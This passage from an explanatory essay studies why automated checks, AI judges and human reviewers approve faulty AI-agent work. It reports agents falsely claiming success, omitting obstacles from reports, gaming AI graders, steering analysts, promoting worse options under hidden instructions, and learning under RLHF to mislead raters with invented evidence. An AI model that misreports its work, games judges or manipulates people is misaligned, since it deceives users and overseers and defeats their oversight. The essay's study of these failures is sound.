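**Missed follow-ups** often begin with a sensible delay. Gemini noticed that a food business's inspection and pickup overlapped and tried to ask about it on day 10, but the contact was unavailable. Everyone was available by day 15, and the deadline wasn't until day 22, but Gemini never went back to the question. Reminders don't always fix this. When the researchers resumed the case with a prompt to review follow-ups and retries, one of three runs acted. It started on day 22 and finished on day 27, five days late.

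Agents followed up much more reliably when a reply told them exactly what to do next. In 225 cases, the shared-harness agents received a reply in time that named the field to correct and the source to supply. They sent an accepted follow-up before the deadline in all 225 cases and settled 200. They had more trouble noticing on their own that they no longer had a reason to wait.

Of all the cases, 18.2% involved the user's preferences, somebody's authorisation or agreement between several parties, but these made up 60.6% of the cases in which a shared-harness agent took an accepted action and still didn't settle the matter. The number of people involved is important because each may have to answer before the next can act. Even an agent that consulted both parties and carried out an authorised step on time could ask for the wrong thing.

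In one of DeepSeek's mortgage cases, a letter granted the borrower a pause in payments because of hardship, but the bank still planned to collect the full instalment. In the successful run, DeepSeek asked the responsible office to apply the pause. In the failed run, it had spoken to the right people but proposed treating the letter as decisive and pausing the payment itself, although only the bank could settle the conflict.

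The simulated people and offices in OptionWorld follow prepared rules, so they don't become less cooperative when an agent is rude or writes at midnight. A real landlord might be harder to deal with after three curt messages. The test is therefore good evidence about persistence and permission, but it doesn't measure trust.

### When agents do it well

Agents can write to people very skilfully. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to 195 medical questions from Reddit. Health professionals who didn't know who had written each reply rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors'. The doctors were volunteers writing short answers in their own time, and the judges weren't the patients,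 so the study doesn't show how ChatGPT compares with a doctor seeing a patient in person.

*Third-Party Evaluators Perceive AI as More Compassionate Than Expert Humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) found the same result in a more demanding comparison. People rated AI replies as more compassionate than those from trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But the raters were again reading messages written to somebody else.

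AI can also help people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed a system that drafts a group statement from members' opinions and revises it in response to their criticism. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system was in an easier position than the kitchenware shop's agent because it had no stake in the dispute, everybody told it what they thought, and it didn't have to deal with them again.

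These results suggest that language models can find the right words. The shop's agent could probably write a kinder refund letter than many of the shop's staff. If it writes a tactless one, better instructions or a better model may well fix this.

### What the AI label takes away

People can value the same words less when they believe a machine wrote them. In *AI Can Help People Feel Heard, but an AI Label Diminishes This Impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that people who had described their own situations felt more heard by AI-written replies than by human-written ones, but felt less heard when they learned that a reply came from AI.

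In *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025), Rubin, Li and colleagues showed people AI-generated replies and told them that either a person or an AI had written them. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found the replies more empathetic and supportive when told a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than understanding.

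Changing only the label doesn't change the reply, so the loss must come from what people believe about the writer. Part of it may be prejudice that fades as people get used to AI. Another part may be reasonable, because a sympathetic message from a person is evidence that somebody spent time on it and chose to care, which the same words from software are not. A better model would write a better message but still wouldn't provide that evidence.

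Knowing that AI wrote a reply can make people value it less without cancelling the advantage of better writing, which may be why Ovsyannikova's raters still preferred the AI replies when they knew the source. A well-written AI letter may help the espresso customer more than a careless human one, but less than the same letter from the manager.

Some dealings require more than good wording:

- **Standing** is the right to act in a matter. The manager can waive the deadline or apologise for the shop, while an agent can do so only if somebody has given it that authority. DeepSeek's failed mortgage request was a mistake about who had the standing to decide.
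- **Accountability** means that somebody has to answer for the result. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. Similarly, Andon Labs, and not Luna, formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, as Fortune (2026) reports. An employee who believes that Luna dismissed them unfairly has to take it up with the company.
- **A shared past** can give weight to words that anybody could write. "I remember when you moved house" means little from an agent that read about it a second earlier.

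An organisation can remedy an agent's lack of authority by letting it approve refunds up to $200, and it can name a person who answers complaints. Better records would let the agent refer accurately to a customer's past dealings with the organisation, but the customer would still know that the agent wasn't involved in them.

The shop could also have the manager read and sign the agent's letter. This makes a person responsible for the decision, and she may remember the customer. But it doesn't fully restore the value of the words. Participants in Rubin's studies who suspected, without being told, that AI had helped a person write a reply found it less empathetic and less supportive.

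## Why software checks and AI judges pass faulty work

A shop uses an agent largely so that a manager doesn't have to look into every case before signing a letter, which means the shop will leave most of the checking to software. It can rely on the agent's own report, test the final state of the shop's records, mark the work against a rubric, or have an AI judge read the transcript of the run. All four can pass faulty work, and adding another check helps only if it draws on information the others lack.

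### What each check can see in the refund case

An agent could mishandle the espresso customer's refund in at least three ways. It could write "your refund has been processed" but never make the payment. It could issue store credit without searching the old chats. Or it could pay the full $240 in cash but send a grudging letter.

| Check | Refund never paid | Store credit instead of cash | Grudging letter |
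|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test of the final state | Fails | Passes, unless whoever wrote the test knew of the promise | Passes |
| Rubric | Fails if a criterion requires a payment record | Passes, unless a criterion covers promises by staff | Passes, unless a criterion covers tone |
| AI judge reading the transcript | May pass if the agent sounds confident | Probably passes, because the promise isn't in the transcript | May fail |

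Store credit can pass all four checks because the agent never opened the chat that contains the promise. The judge would have to search the old chats itself to catch the error.

Final-state tests can catch more errors in a benchmark than in a shop because the benchmark's designers have already worked out the right answer to each task, while nobody has done so for a new customer's request. A program can confirm that $240 of store credit matches the agent's decision, but not that store credit was the right decision. It also can't tell from the final record whether the agent followed the required steps.

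### Reports that the records contradict

A false success is an agent's report that a task is done when the records show that it isn't. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happened in 9,876 customer-service runs by eight families of models on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agent failed the task in 1,730 of them.

Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases like "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases like "I'm unable to" as an admission of failure. Of the failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success and 753 (44%) with an admission of failure. The remaining 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. Human review of 200 labels confirmed 91.5% of them.

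The share of failed runs in which the model wrongly reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Across all runs, including successful ones, about 6% ended in a false success. A shop with similar results would wrongly tell about one customer in sixteen that the matter was settled.

The label includes some messages that are literally true. For example, an agent could accurately write "your store credit has been issued" but still have failed the task because the customer was due cash.

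Reasoning before answering didn't reliably prevent false success. Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model, tended in these runs to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

False success made up 3% of failures in telecoms support, compared with 45 to 48% in airline and retail tasks. The simulated telecoms customer can check the result independently, which may discourage or correct false claims. However, there were only 15 cases, and telecoms differs from the other fields in other ways too. The espresso customer could similarly check her bank account, though perhaps only several days after the conversation ends.

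Advani found higher rates of false success reports on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agents finish by recording "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent recorded a result, 76% were reported as successes. The rate ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeekCoder. This excludes 1,042 runs in which the same kinds of agent stopped without reporting anything. If all of those failed too, including them lowers the overall rate to about 49%. The models tested are old, and include GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo.

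Agents still report faulty work as finished. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, on which the best models score 98%. Across the models tested, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The grading gives partial credit, so most of these attempts may have been nearly right.

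Many of the lost points came from misreading values on the screen. An agent that reads 1,180 as 1,130 and copies the wrong number into a report gets no error message, so it has no particular reason to doubt the result. An agent that claims a payment it never made could have noticed that no payment tool had run. Both reports sound equally confident, but a check of the tool calls would catch only the missing payment.

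### Obstacles left out of the report

A report can also mislead by omission. Suppose the agent tries to open the shop's chat archive, gets an error and carries on. It then writes that it issued store credit under the 60-day loyalty rule. This is true, but a supervisor who knew about the error would have looked in the archive before approving.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests, its two new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended, the new models scored about the same as the older one.

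Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. This suggests that the models can recognise an obstacle as worth reporting when prompted. The problem therefore lies partly in the harness, and a company that uses the same models in its own software may have to write such instructions itself.

Software can help without interpreting the agent's closing report. A harness records every tool call that returns an error, and it could attach a list of these errors to the report. Many would be harmless, such as a mistyped folder name that the agent then corrected, so somebody would still have to decide which ones mattered. The list also wouldn't include a search that the agent never tried.

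### Why AI judges believe the agent

Advani tested five models as AI judges on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs. They were poor at noticing when the agent said it had made a refund but hadn't, although a judge that reads the whole transcript should be able to.

The results use AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Ties count as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

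Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score of any AI judge on tau2-bench, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the message included. Giving it the actions that the agent should have taken raised the 0.58 only to 0.63, although comparing them with the agent's actual actions would have exposed many of the failures.

AI judges pass faulty work partly because agents describe it confidently. On a completeness scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges scored runs where the agent claimed success 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs where it admitted failure, regardless of what had actually happened. A judge can reasonably believe an agent that admits failure, but a claim of success is weaker evidence because agents also make it when they have failed.

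A judge that believes every claim of success would also be right most of the time. There were 8,146 successful runs and 616 false successes. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, the judge would be right in 93% of these cases but catch none of the false successes. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could conclude that the judge was working well.

On AppWorld, the judges saw only a list of the agent's software calls and sometimes the task. The best AUROC was 0.54, which GPT-4o reached after the prompt explained that calls that only read data can't complete a task that requires a change. Advani attributes the poor results to judges taking long, complicated sequences of calls as a sign of completion. This is plausible, since an agent that has opened 30 records looks busier than one that has opened three, but Advani doesn't separately measure this effect or that of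 confident wording.

The score of 0.54 is also weaker evidence than it looks. The AppWorld test compared false successes with admitted failures, so the agent had failed in every run. A judge that correctly marked them all as failures would have scored 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.27, with the same hint about read-only calls, is more revealing because the model usually rated the false successes as more likely to have succeeded than the admitted failures.

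All five judges date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may be much better at comparing a transcript with a list of required actions. But even a better model couldn't find the espresso customer's promise, because it isn't in the transcript.

### Simple detectors and where they stop working

Advani also used labelled examples to train small programs to detect false success. The programs count the words and pairs of words in a transcript, give extra weight to the less common ones, and learn which tend to accompany false success. On tau2-bench tasks that weren't in the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, above the best AI judge's 0.64. Each check takes about a thousandth of a second, compared with about four seconds for an AI judge.

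The detectors' AUROC of up to 0.95 on AppWorld is less useful because it measures how well they separate false successes from admitted failures, which a company could do by reading the status the agent recorded.

Another comparison exaggerates the detectors' advantage. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the detector found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's runs and about 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of its runs could have found only about 22% of the false successes (10/45). AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it gives the fairer comparison.

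The detector's figures are still good enough for choosing which cases to review. Suppose a shop has 1,000 cases, 70 of them false successes. If the detector flags 100 cases, about 50 will be false successes and 50 false alarms, and it will miss the other 20 false successes. A random sample of 100 cases would include about seven false successes.

The detectors worked well on a family of models left out of training, with average scores of 0.90 to 0.91. But a detector trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70, because it had learned the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained on 2024 models and tested on newer ones, the score was about 0.73.

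With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field, the simplest detector's score recovered to 0.83. But if 6% of a company's cases were false successes, it would need to check more than 1,600 by hand to find 100 of them.

The detectors' verdicts also depend on how agents write and act. Advani had GPT-4o rewrite 50 honest admissions of failure as confident reports of success, and the detector's verdict changed on ten of them. For the missing refund, searching the payment records for $240 is more reliable than reading the transcript. But that works only for claims that should have left a record, so a claim like "I checked her earlier conversations carefully" needs a different test.

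### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric can cover tone, completeness and other qualities that the final state doesn't show. Its main weakness is usually missing criteria, more than mistakes in applying the ones it has.

Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, work must meet all of them, and the judge gets each verdict wrong 10% of the time, independently. Flawless work passes only 43% of the time (0.9^8). Work with one fault passes about 5% of the time, because the judge has to miss that fault and get the other seven verdicts right. Strict rubrics therefore reject good work far more often than they pass work with a fault they cover, and they give no protection against faults that no criterion mentions.

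*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) gives an idea of how much a set of checks can miss. It examines a healthcare practice's software, which an operator without formal training in software engineering built with coding agents. She and the agents added checks over several months, often after something went wrong. Ferris and Bonilla compared these checks with 84 items from outside security standards and health-privacy rules, and the checks covered 69 of them. That is a good result for someone learning from her own failures, but 15 recognised concerns had no check. A refund letter has no outside standard, so a comparison like this can't reveal the gaps in its checks.

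**Work can also meet every criterion and still be poor.** A shop might require its letters to state the refund amount, explain the rule, thank the customer, apologise for any delay and offer further help. An agent can do all five in a letter so long that the customer doesn't find the refund until the fourth paragraph. Adding a criterion for length would fix that letter, but the next one might be short and cold. The reader responds to how a letter's features work together, which criteria for single features don't measure.

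Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a test of programming agents, addresses part of this problem by giving its criteria different weights and making some of them blocking. A solution that fails a blocking criterion scores zero, so neat formatting can't make up for a broken function. But someone still has to foresee the fault and write a blocking criterion for it.

Higher standards can change which model looks best. SWE-2 scored 50% on the previous version of FrontierCode, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon's 47.5%. On the new version, which requires more thorough and better-designed solutions, it scored 23.9%, behind Gemini's 26.3%. The new version's tasks are also larger and more varied, so the stricter criteria may explain only part of the change.

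### Errors that the judge shares with the agent

An AI judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent it checks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10% of cases. A judge that misses 20% of those mistakes at random lets through mistakes in 2% of all cases. A judge that was trained in a similar way to the agent and makes the same wrong assumptions might miss 80% of them, which would let through mistakes in 8% of all cases.

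In the healthcare project, the agents that reviewed the code didn't see the conversation in which another agent had written it. This should have stopped them from adopting its reasoning. But Ferris and Bonilla note that the builder and the reviewers were all Claude models, so they may have had the same blind spots. For difficult decisions, the operator also consulted models from other companies, which didn't see one another's answers.

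Running the same model again has similar limits. For four of the models Artificial Analysis tested, 29 to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong in every attempt. Comparing several attempts wouldn't reveal those errors, because the attempts would agree.

An agent may also learn what judges like. Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, a judge's approval becomes weaker evidence of good work as agents get better at winning it.

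### Measuring judges against experts who disagree

The AI judges in ShellBench and CXBench ruled on narrow criteria, and people mostly agreed with them. *TASTE* compared AI judges with professional designers and showed that the judges can do much worse on questions of taste.

Even an excellent judge can't agree with every expert when the experts disagree. Suppose that there is a shared standard, that each expert applies it correctly with probability q, and that their mistakes are independent. Two experts choosing between two options then agree with probability

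A = q² + (1 − q)²

The creative-writing experts who compared literary passages agreed about 75% of the time. If each expert independently applies the standard correctly with the same probability, that probability is about 85%. A judge that applied the standard perfectly would then match a single expert only 85% of the time, and the majority of three experts about 94% of the time. An AI judge that agrees with one expert 80% of the time may therefore be applying the standard correctly more than 80% of the time.

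The calculation fails if the experts don't share a standard. If some prefer spare prose and others rich prose, a judge trained on the majority's verdicts would learn the larger group's taste. More ratings would make the judge's agreement with the majority look more certain without showing that the minority was wrong. For the shop's letters, a judge that matched the shop manager's taste might be more useful than one that matched the average expert's.

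### Checks that stop working unnoticed

Automatic checks are also software and can fail. Several monitors in the healthcare project confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report left checks that returned no result out of its pass rate.

In an invented example of that last fault, a company has 100 checks. Ten don't run, and 88 of the other 90 pass. The report leaves out the ten and gives a pass rate of 98%, although only 88% of all the checks are known to have passed. If the ten all depend on the same broken connection, the report may contain no evidence about one part of the system.

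A false alarm can also do damage if software acts on it. A monitor in the same project wrongly classified a long but legitimate job as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's work.

To remedy this, the operator deliberately recreated a fault and confirmed that the check failed. The shop could do the same by adding a written promise to an invented customer's old chats and seeing whether its checks flag store credit as an error. The operator's case shows why a passing check is convincing only if somebody has seen it fail when it should. Ferris and Bonilla reconstructed the case from project records and interviews with the operator, but it is a single case, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

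### Outcomes that leave no record

Some faults leave no evidence that a check could find. If the espresso customer feels insulted and never orders again, the shop's database shows one refund and no further purchases. The database would look the same if she had moved abroad or had all the pans she needed. Complaints reveal some faults but miss others, because a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may write in, while one who is refunded too much probably won't.

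The shop could randomly assign half its refund letters to the agent and half to staff, then count how many customers return within a year. Suppose 60% of customers return after a letter from staff and 55% after one from the agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 1,500 customers in each group. Even then, after waiting a year, it would learn only that the agent's letters lose more customers, not which letters lose them.

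How far the letter falls short of a better one the agent didn't write is even harder to measure. A check compares the letter with a rule, a criterion or a stored answer, and none of these contains the four-sentence version an experienced manager would have sent. Asking the agent for five drafts gives the judge something to compare, but if all five open with an apology, the judge can't choose one that doesn't.

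Benchmark designers tend to leave out work that is hard to check. In *说一个反常识的真相，Agent如今在真实工作场景的成功率依然很低*, the Chinese blogger 数字生命卡兹克 describes how a team at Alibaba's international trading site built a test of agents in online commerce. The team extracted 200,000 workflows from about 1.6 million conversations, narrowed them to roughly 2,000 with high commercial value, and kept 107 tasks that others could reproduce and whose results could be clearly judged. Some of the other 1,900 or so may have been hard to reproduce for purely technical reasons, but selecting tasks this way favours work such as reconciling orders over work such as keeping a supplier's goodwill. A company that chooses an agent by its score therefore learns least about the work that its own checks are also least able to cover.

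## Why people approve faulty work

When software checks can't tell good work from bad, a company can have a person approve the work. The kitchenware shop requires approval for refunds above $200, so a supervisor will see the agent's proposal to give the espresso customer store credit. She may well approve it, because nothing on her screen suggests that an old chat matters.

### The steps of a review

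A reviewer has to complete four steps to stop a fault:

1. Suspect that something may be wrong.
2. Choose a check that would reveal the fault.
3. Read the result correctly.
4. Fix the work or send it back.

The supervisor can fail at any of these four steps. She may be suspicious but check only the delivery date, which is correct. She may find the old chat but mistake the promise in it for small talk. Or she may recognise the promise and approve a cash refund without cancelling the store credit. A reviewer who completes each step 80% of the time stops only 41% of faults (0.8^4).

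Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, followed 36 people through these steps as they wrote short Python programs with a coding agent. Of each person's six tasks, the agent's code was correct in two, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in two, which passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

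In one task, an agent's code had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

The table follows the 71 silent-defect tasks that had a recorded outcome.

| What the participant did | Tasks | Lost since the previous step |
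|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | |
| Made any check beyond the required one | 65 | 6 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 25 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 5 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 |

Participants also fixed two defects without a check aimed at the task's risks, bringing the total fixed to 28 of 71 (39%). The defect survived in the other 43 tasks. Laziness explains little of this, since participants skipped extra checks in only six tasks. In 23 of the 43, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code.

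They also usually didn't know that they had failed. In 34 of those 43 tasks (79%), participants rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was 4.5 on the billing task, where 75% of participants fixed the defect, and 4.1 on a timetable task, where 8% did. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether the work is correct.

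Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked works slightly better. The sixteen who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. They also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of that time was spent repairing it.

Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The tasks were short and the researchers planted the defects, so professionals reviewing code that they will have to maintain may do better, although they may also have less time.

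### Failures that announce themselves

Participants easily identified the faulty code when the checks failed and a comment described the problem. When a failure is visible, the reviewer doesn't have to do the first two steps. Seeing one also seems to make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The evidence for this brief effect is only suggestive, because those 11 tasks came from just six people and, overall, participants were no more likely to fix silent defects that came after a visible failure than those that came before one.

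Passing tests can lead people to approve faulty code. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct, partly because the code was hard to review. The developers were experienced, used agents heavily, and aimed for efficient oversight more than perfect oversight.

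One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that she stopped checking once she knew that the system was "doing a good job". When faults are rare and easy to repair, reading everything wastes time, so this can be reasonable. But work with a hidden fault looks like a success, so a run of apparently good results may include faults that nobody noticed.

### How much faulty work gets through

Let f be the share of the agent's work that is faulty, c the share of faults that the reviewer catches, and a the share of sound work that she approves. The share of approved work that is faulty is then

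f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)a]

Suppose that 20% of the work is faulty and that the reviewer catches 40% of faults and approves 95% of sound work. Of 1,000 pieces, 200 are faulty and 120 of those get through. She also approves 760 of the 800 sound pieces. So 120 of the 880 approved pieces, or 13.6%, are faulty. Changing only the catch rate gives these results:

| Faults caught | Approved work that is faulty |
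|---|---|
| 0% | 20.8% |
| 20% | 17.4% |
| 40% | 13.6% |
| 60% | 9.5% |
| 80% | 5.0% |
| 95% | 1.3% |

If a reviewer catches no faults, the share of approved work that is faulty is slightly higher than it would be without review, because she still rejects some sound work. To halve that share from the original 20%, she has to catch about 58% of faults, well above the 39% that participants caught when defects were silent.

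A better agent changes the result more than a moderately better reviewer. If only 5% of the work is faulty, the same reviewer brings the share down to 3.2%. But she now finds one fault in every 50 pieces she reads, instead of one in every 12 or 13, which makes it harder to stay alert. If her catch rate fell to 10%, 4.7% of approved work would be faulty, barely below the original 5%. The formula counts every fault equally, but a company may care far more about one wrongly paid invoice than about ten clumsy sentences.

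### Adopting the agent's choices

People who work alongside an agent can also adopt its decisions before any review begins. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial at Anthropic in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code to estimate the effect of an advisory programme on a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend extending or ending it.

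The analysis involved four choices with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, describes:

- Measure crop yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs.
- Adjust for differences between farms, or compare how much each group of farms changed over time.
- Assess all the cooperative's farms, or only those enrolled in the programme.
- Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more.

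For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The coin flip therefore changed the chance of choosing a given option by 72 percentage points (86 − 14), so the opposite flip would have reversed the choice on roughly seven decisions in ten.

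When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. They may be right, because somebody who accepts a good argument can fairly call the conclusion their own. But a manager who read the explanations wouldn't know where the arguments had come from.

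KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) found that in 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the analyst took a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The effect on the final recommendation is less certain. The agent's assigned preference about the recommendation shifted it by 17 points, which could be chance. However, the four earlier coin flips together predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

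Both options were defensible, so the 86% isn't an error rate. The researchers had told the agent to advocate one side, which could make it more persuasive than an ordinary assistant. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. This weakens the safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the data, though that alone is unlikely to explain an effect of 72 points.

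Agents also favour some options without being told to. In a comparison that KIberblick describes, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten companies use the same model and reach the same conclusion, they may agree because of the model's default preference rather than because each company's analysis independently supported it.

Working with the agent also had large benefits. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, states that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. An analyst who ignored the agent to protect her independence might therefore produce worse work.

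### When the advice is worse

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment published in *PNAS* in September 2026. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones, and some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option.

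Those advisers made people's odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times higher. In the financial decisions, the shift was as large as 38 percentage points. Yet 76% to 87% of participants called the advisers helpful. Few companies would deploy an agent with such instructions, but the result shows that user satisfaction is weak evidence of good advice.

Professional experience doesn't reliably prevent this kind of influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued homes after seeing a manipulated listing price. The price influenced them as much as it did students. The students admitted that it had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly insisted they had relied on the property's features. In another study, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers missed more of the difficult cancers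 when they used a computer aid, though six is a small group.

### Models trained to win approval

Reviewers' weaknesses matter more if models learn to exploit them during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's ratings. If raters approve of whatever sounds right, RLHF can reward sounding right, much as it can reward typical answers when raters prefer the familiar.

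*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. To imitate human checking, the experiment rewarded each program that passed the two simplest tests for its task. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

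Training the models made people approve the work more often but barely made it more correct. The share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose from 30% to 48%. The share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65% with one kind of reward and from 47% to 70% with another. After training, the model that answered questions invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The model that wrote programs produced code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests evaluators wrote.

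If 20% of programs were faulty and people approved 95% of the sound ones, that change in the programming result would raise the faulty share of approved work from 7.2% to 11.2%, according to the approval formula.

The story results no longer look like good evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the experiment's code cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward model that stood in for human raters didn't see the stories. The answering model could hardly learn to answer correctly, so persuasion was the main way to earn a reward.

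Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training in one of the story settings with the full text, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and correctness no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions.

Wen's team replied to the critique in the version posted on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long texts is common in training software, and that real raters can't read a whole source document for every answer either. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because a supervisor approving 40 refunds a day won't read every old chat. But most developers would try to give the model itself enough information to answer. The programming result holds up better,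 since even the critics would be somewhat surprised if cutting the texts explained most of it.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded small Qwen3 models only for changing a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, the model went from inventing about one false claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Developers of office agents don't reward persuasion directly, but a reward based on customers' ratings or managers' approvals could come close to doing so if nobody also checks the facts.

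### Feedback that comes too late

People can learn to distrust a bad assistant if they soon find out it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received helpful or unhelpful hints. When they got feedback on their answers, reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%, while reliance on helpful ones stayed about the same. Without feedback, reliance on unhelpful hints showed no clear trend.

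Work that depends on judgement and relationships rarely gives people clear feedback on whether a decision was right. Suppose an agent reads 200 job applications and recommends five people, and a manager hires one who turns out badly eight months later. The agent may have misread the applications, but the manager may also have interviewed poorly, the team may have given the new employee no help, or the job may have changed. The manager also never learns how the 195 rejected applicants would have done, so nobody would notice if the agent had rejected an excellent one.

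Delayed feedback also lets an error repeat. A supervisor who approves 20 slightly cold letters a day will have approved about 2,500 after six months, when the shop might first notice that fewer customers are coming back. By then she has a long record of approvals without complaints, which can make her more confident in the agent.

Sometimes faulty work causes problems for a colleague much sooner. In 2025, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time employees in the US about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to be useful. Forty per cent said they had received some in the previous month, and they estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. They may have blamed AI for work that a colleague had done badly without it.

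If a faulty report wastes two hours of a colleague's time, 20% of reports are faulty and a reviewer catches 40% of the faults, each review saves the colleague about 10 minutes on average (0.2 × 0.4 × 120). A five-minute review would save the company time overall, but the time saved is the colleague's, not the reviewer's. The reviewer also gets no feedback unless the colleague complains.

### What helps reviewers

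**Aiming the review at named risks** has the best support. In the programming study, participants fixed 26 of 40 silent defects (65%) when they checked a risk specific to the task, but only 2 of 31 (6%) when they did not. Nobody in the study was told to look for particular risks, and better programmers may have chosen better checks, so such an instruction might help less than these figures suggest.

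For the refund, "search earlier chats for anything staff promised" would be a more useful prompt than "check this refund", which encourages the supervisor to reread the proposal. But a list of such prompts, like a rubric, covers only the problems somebody has thought of. In five tasks, participants tested plausible risks unrelated to the actual defect, and a supervisor who always searches for promises may stop noticing other problems.

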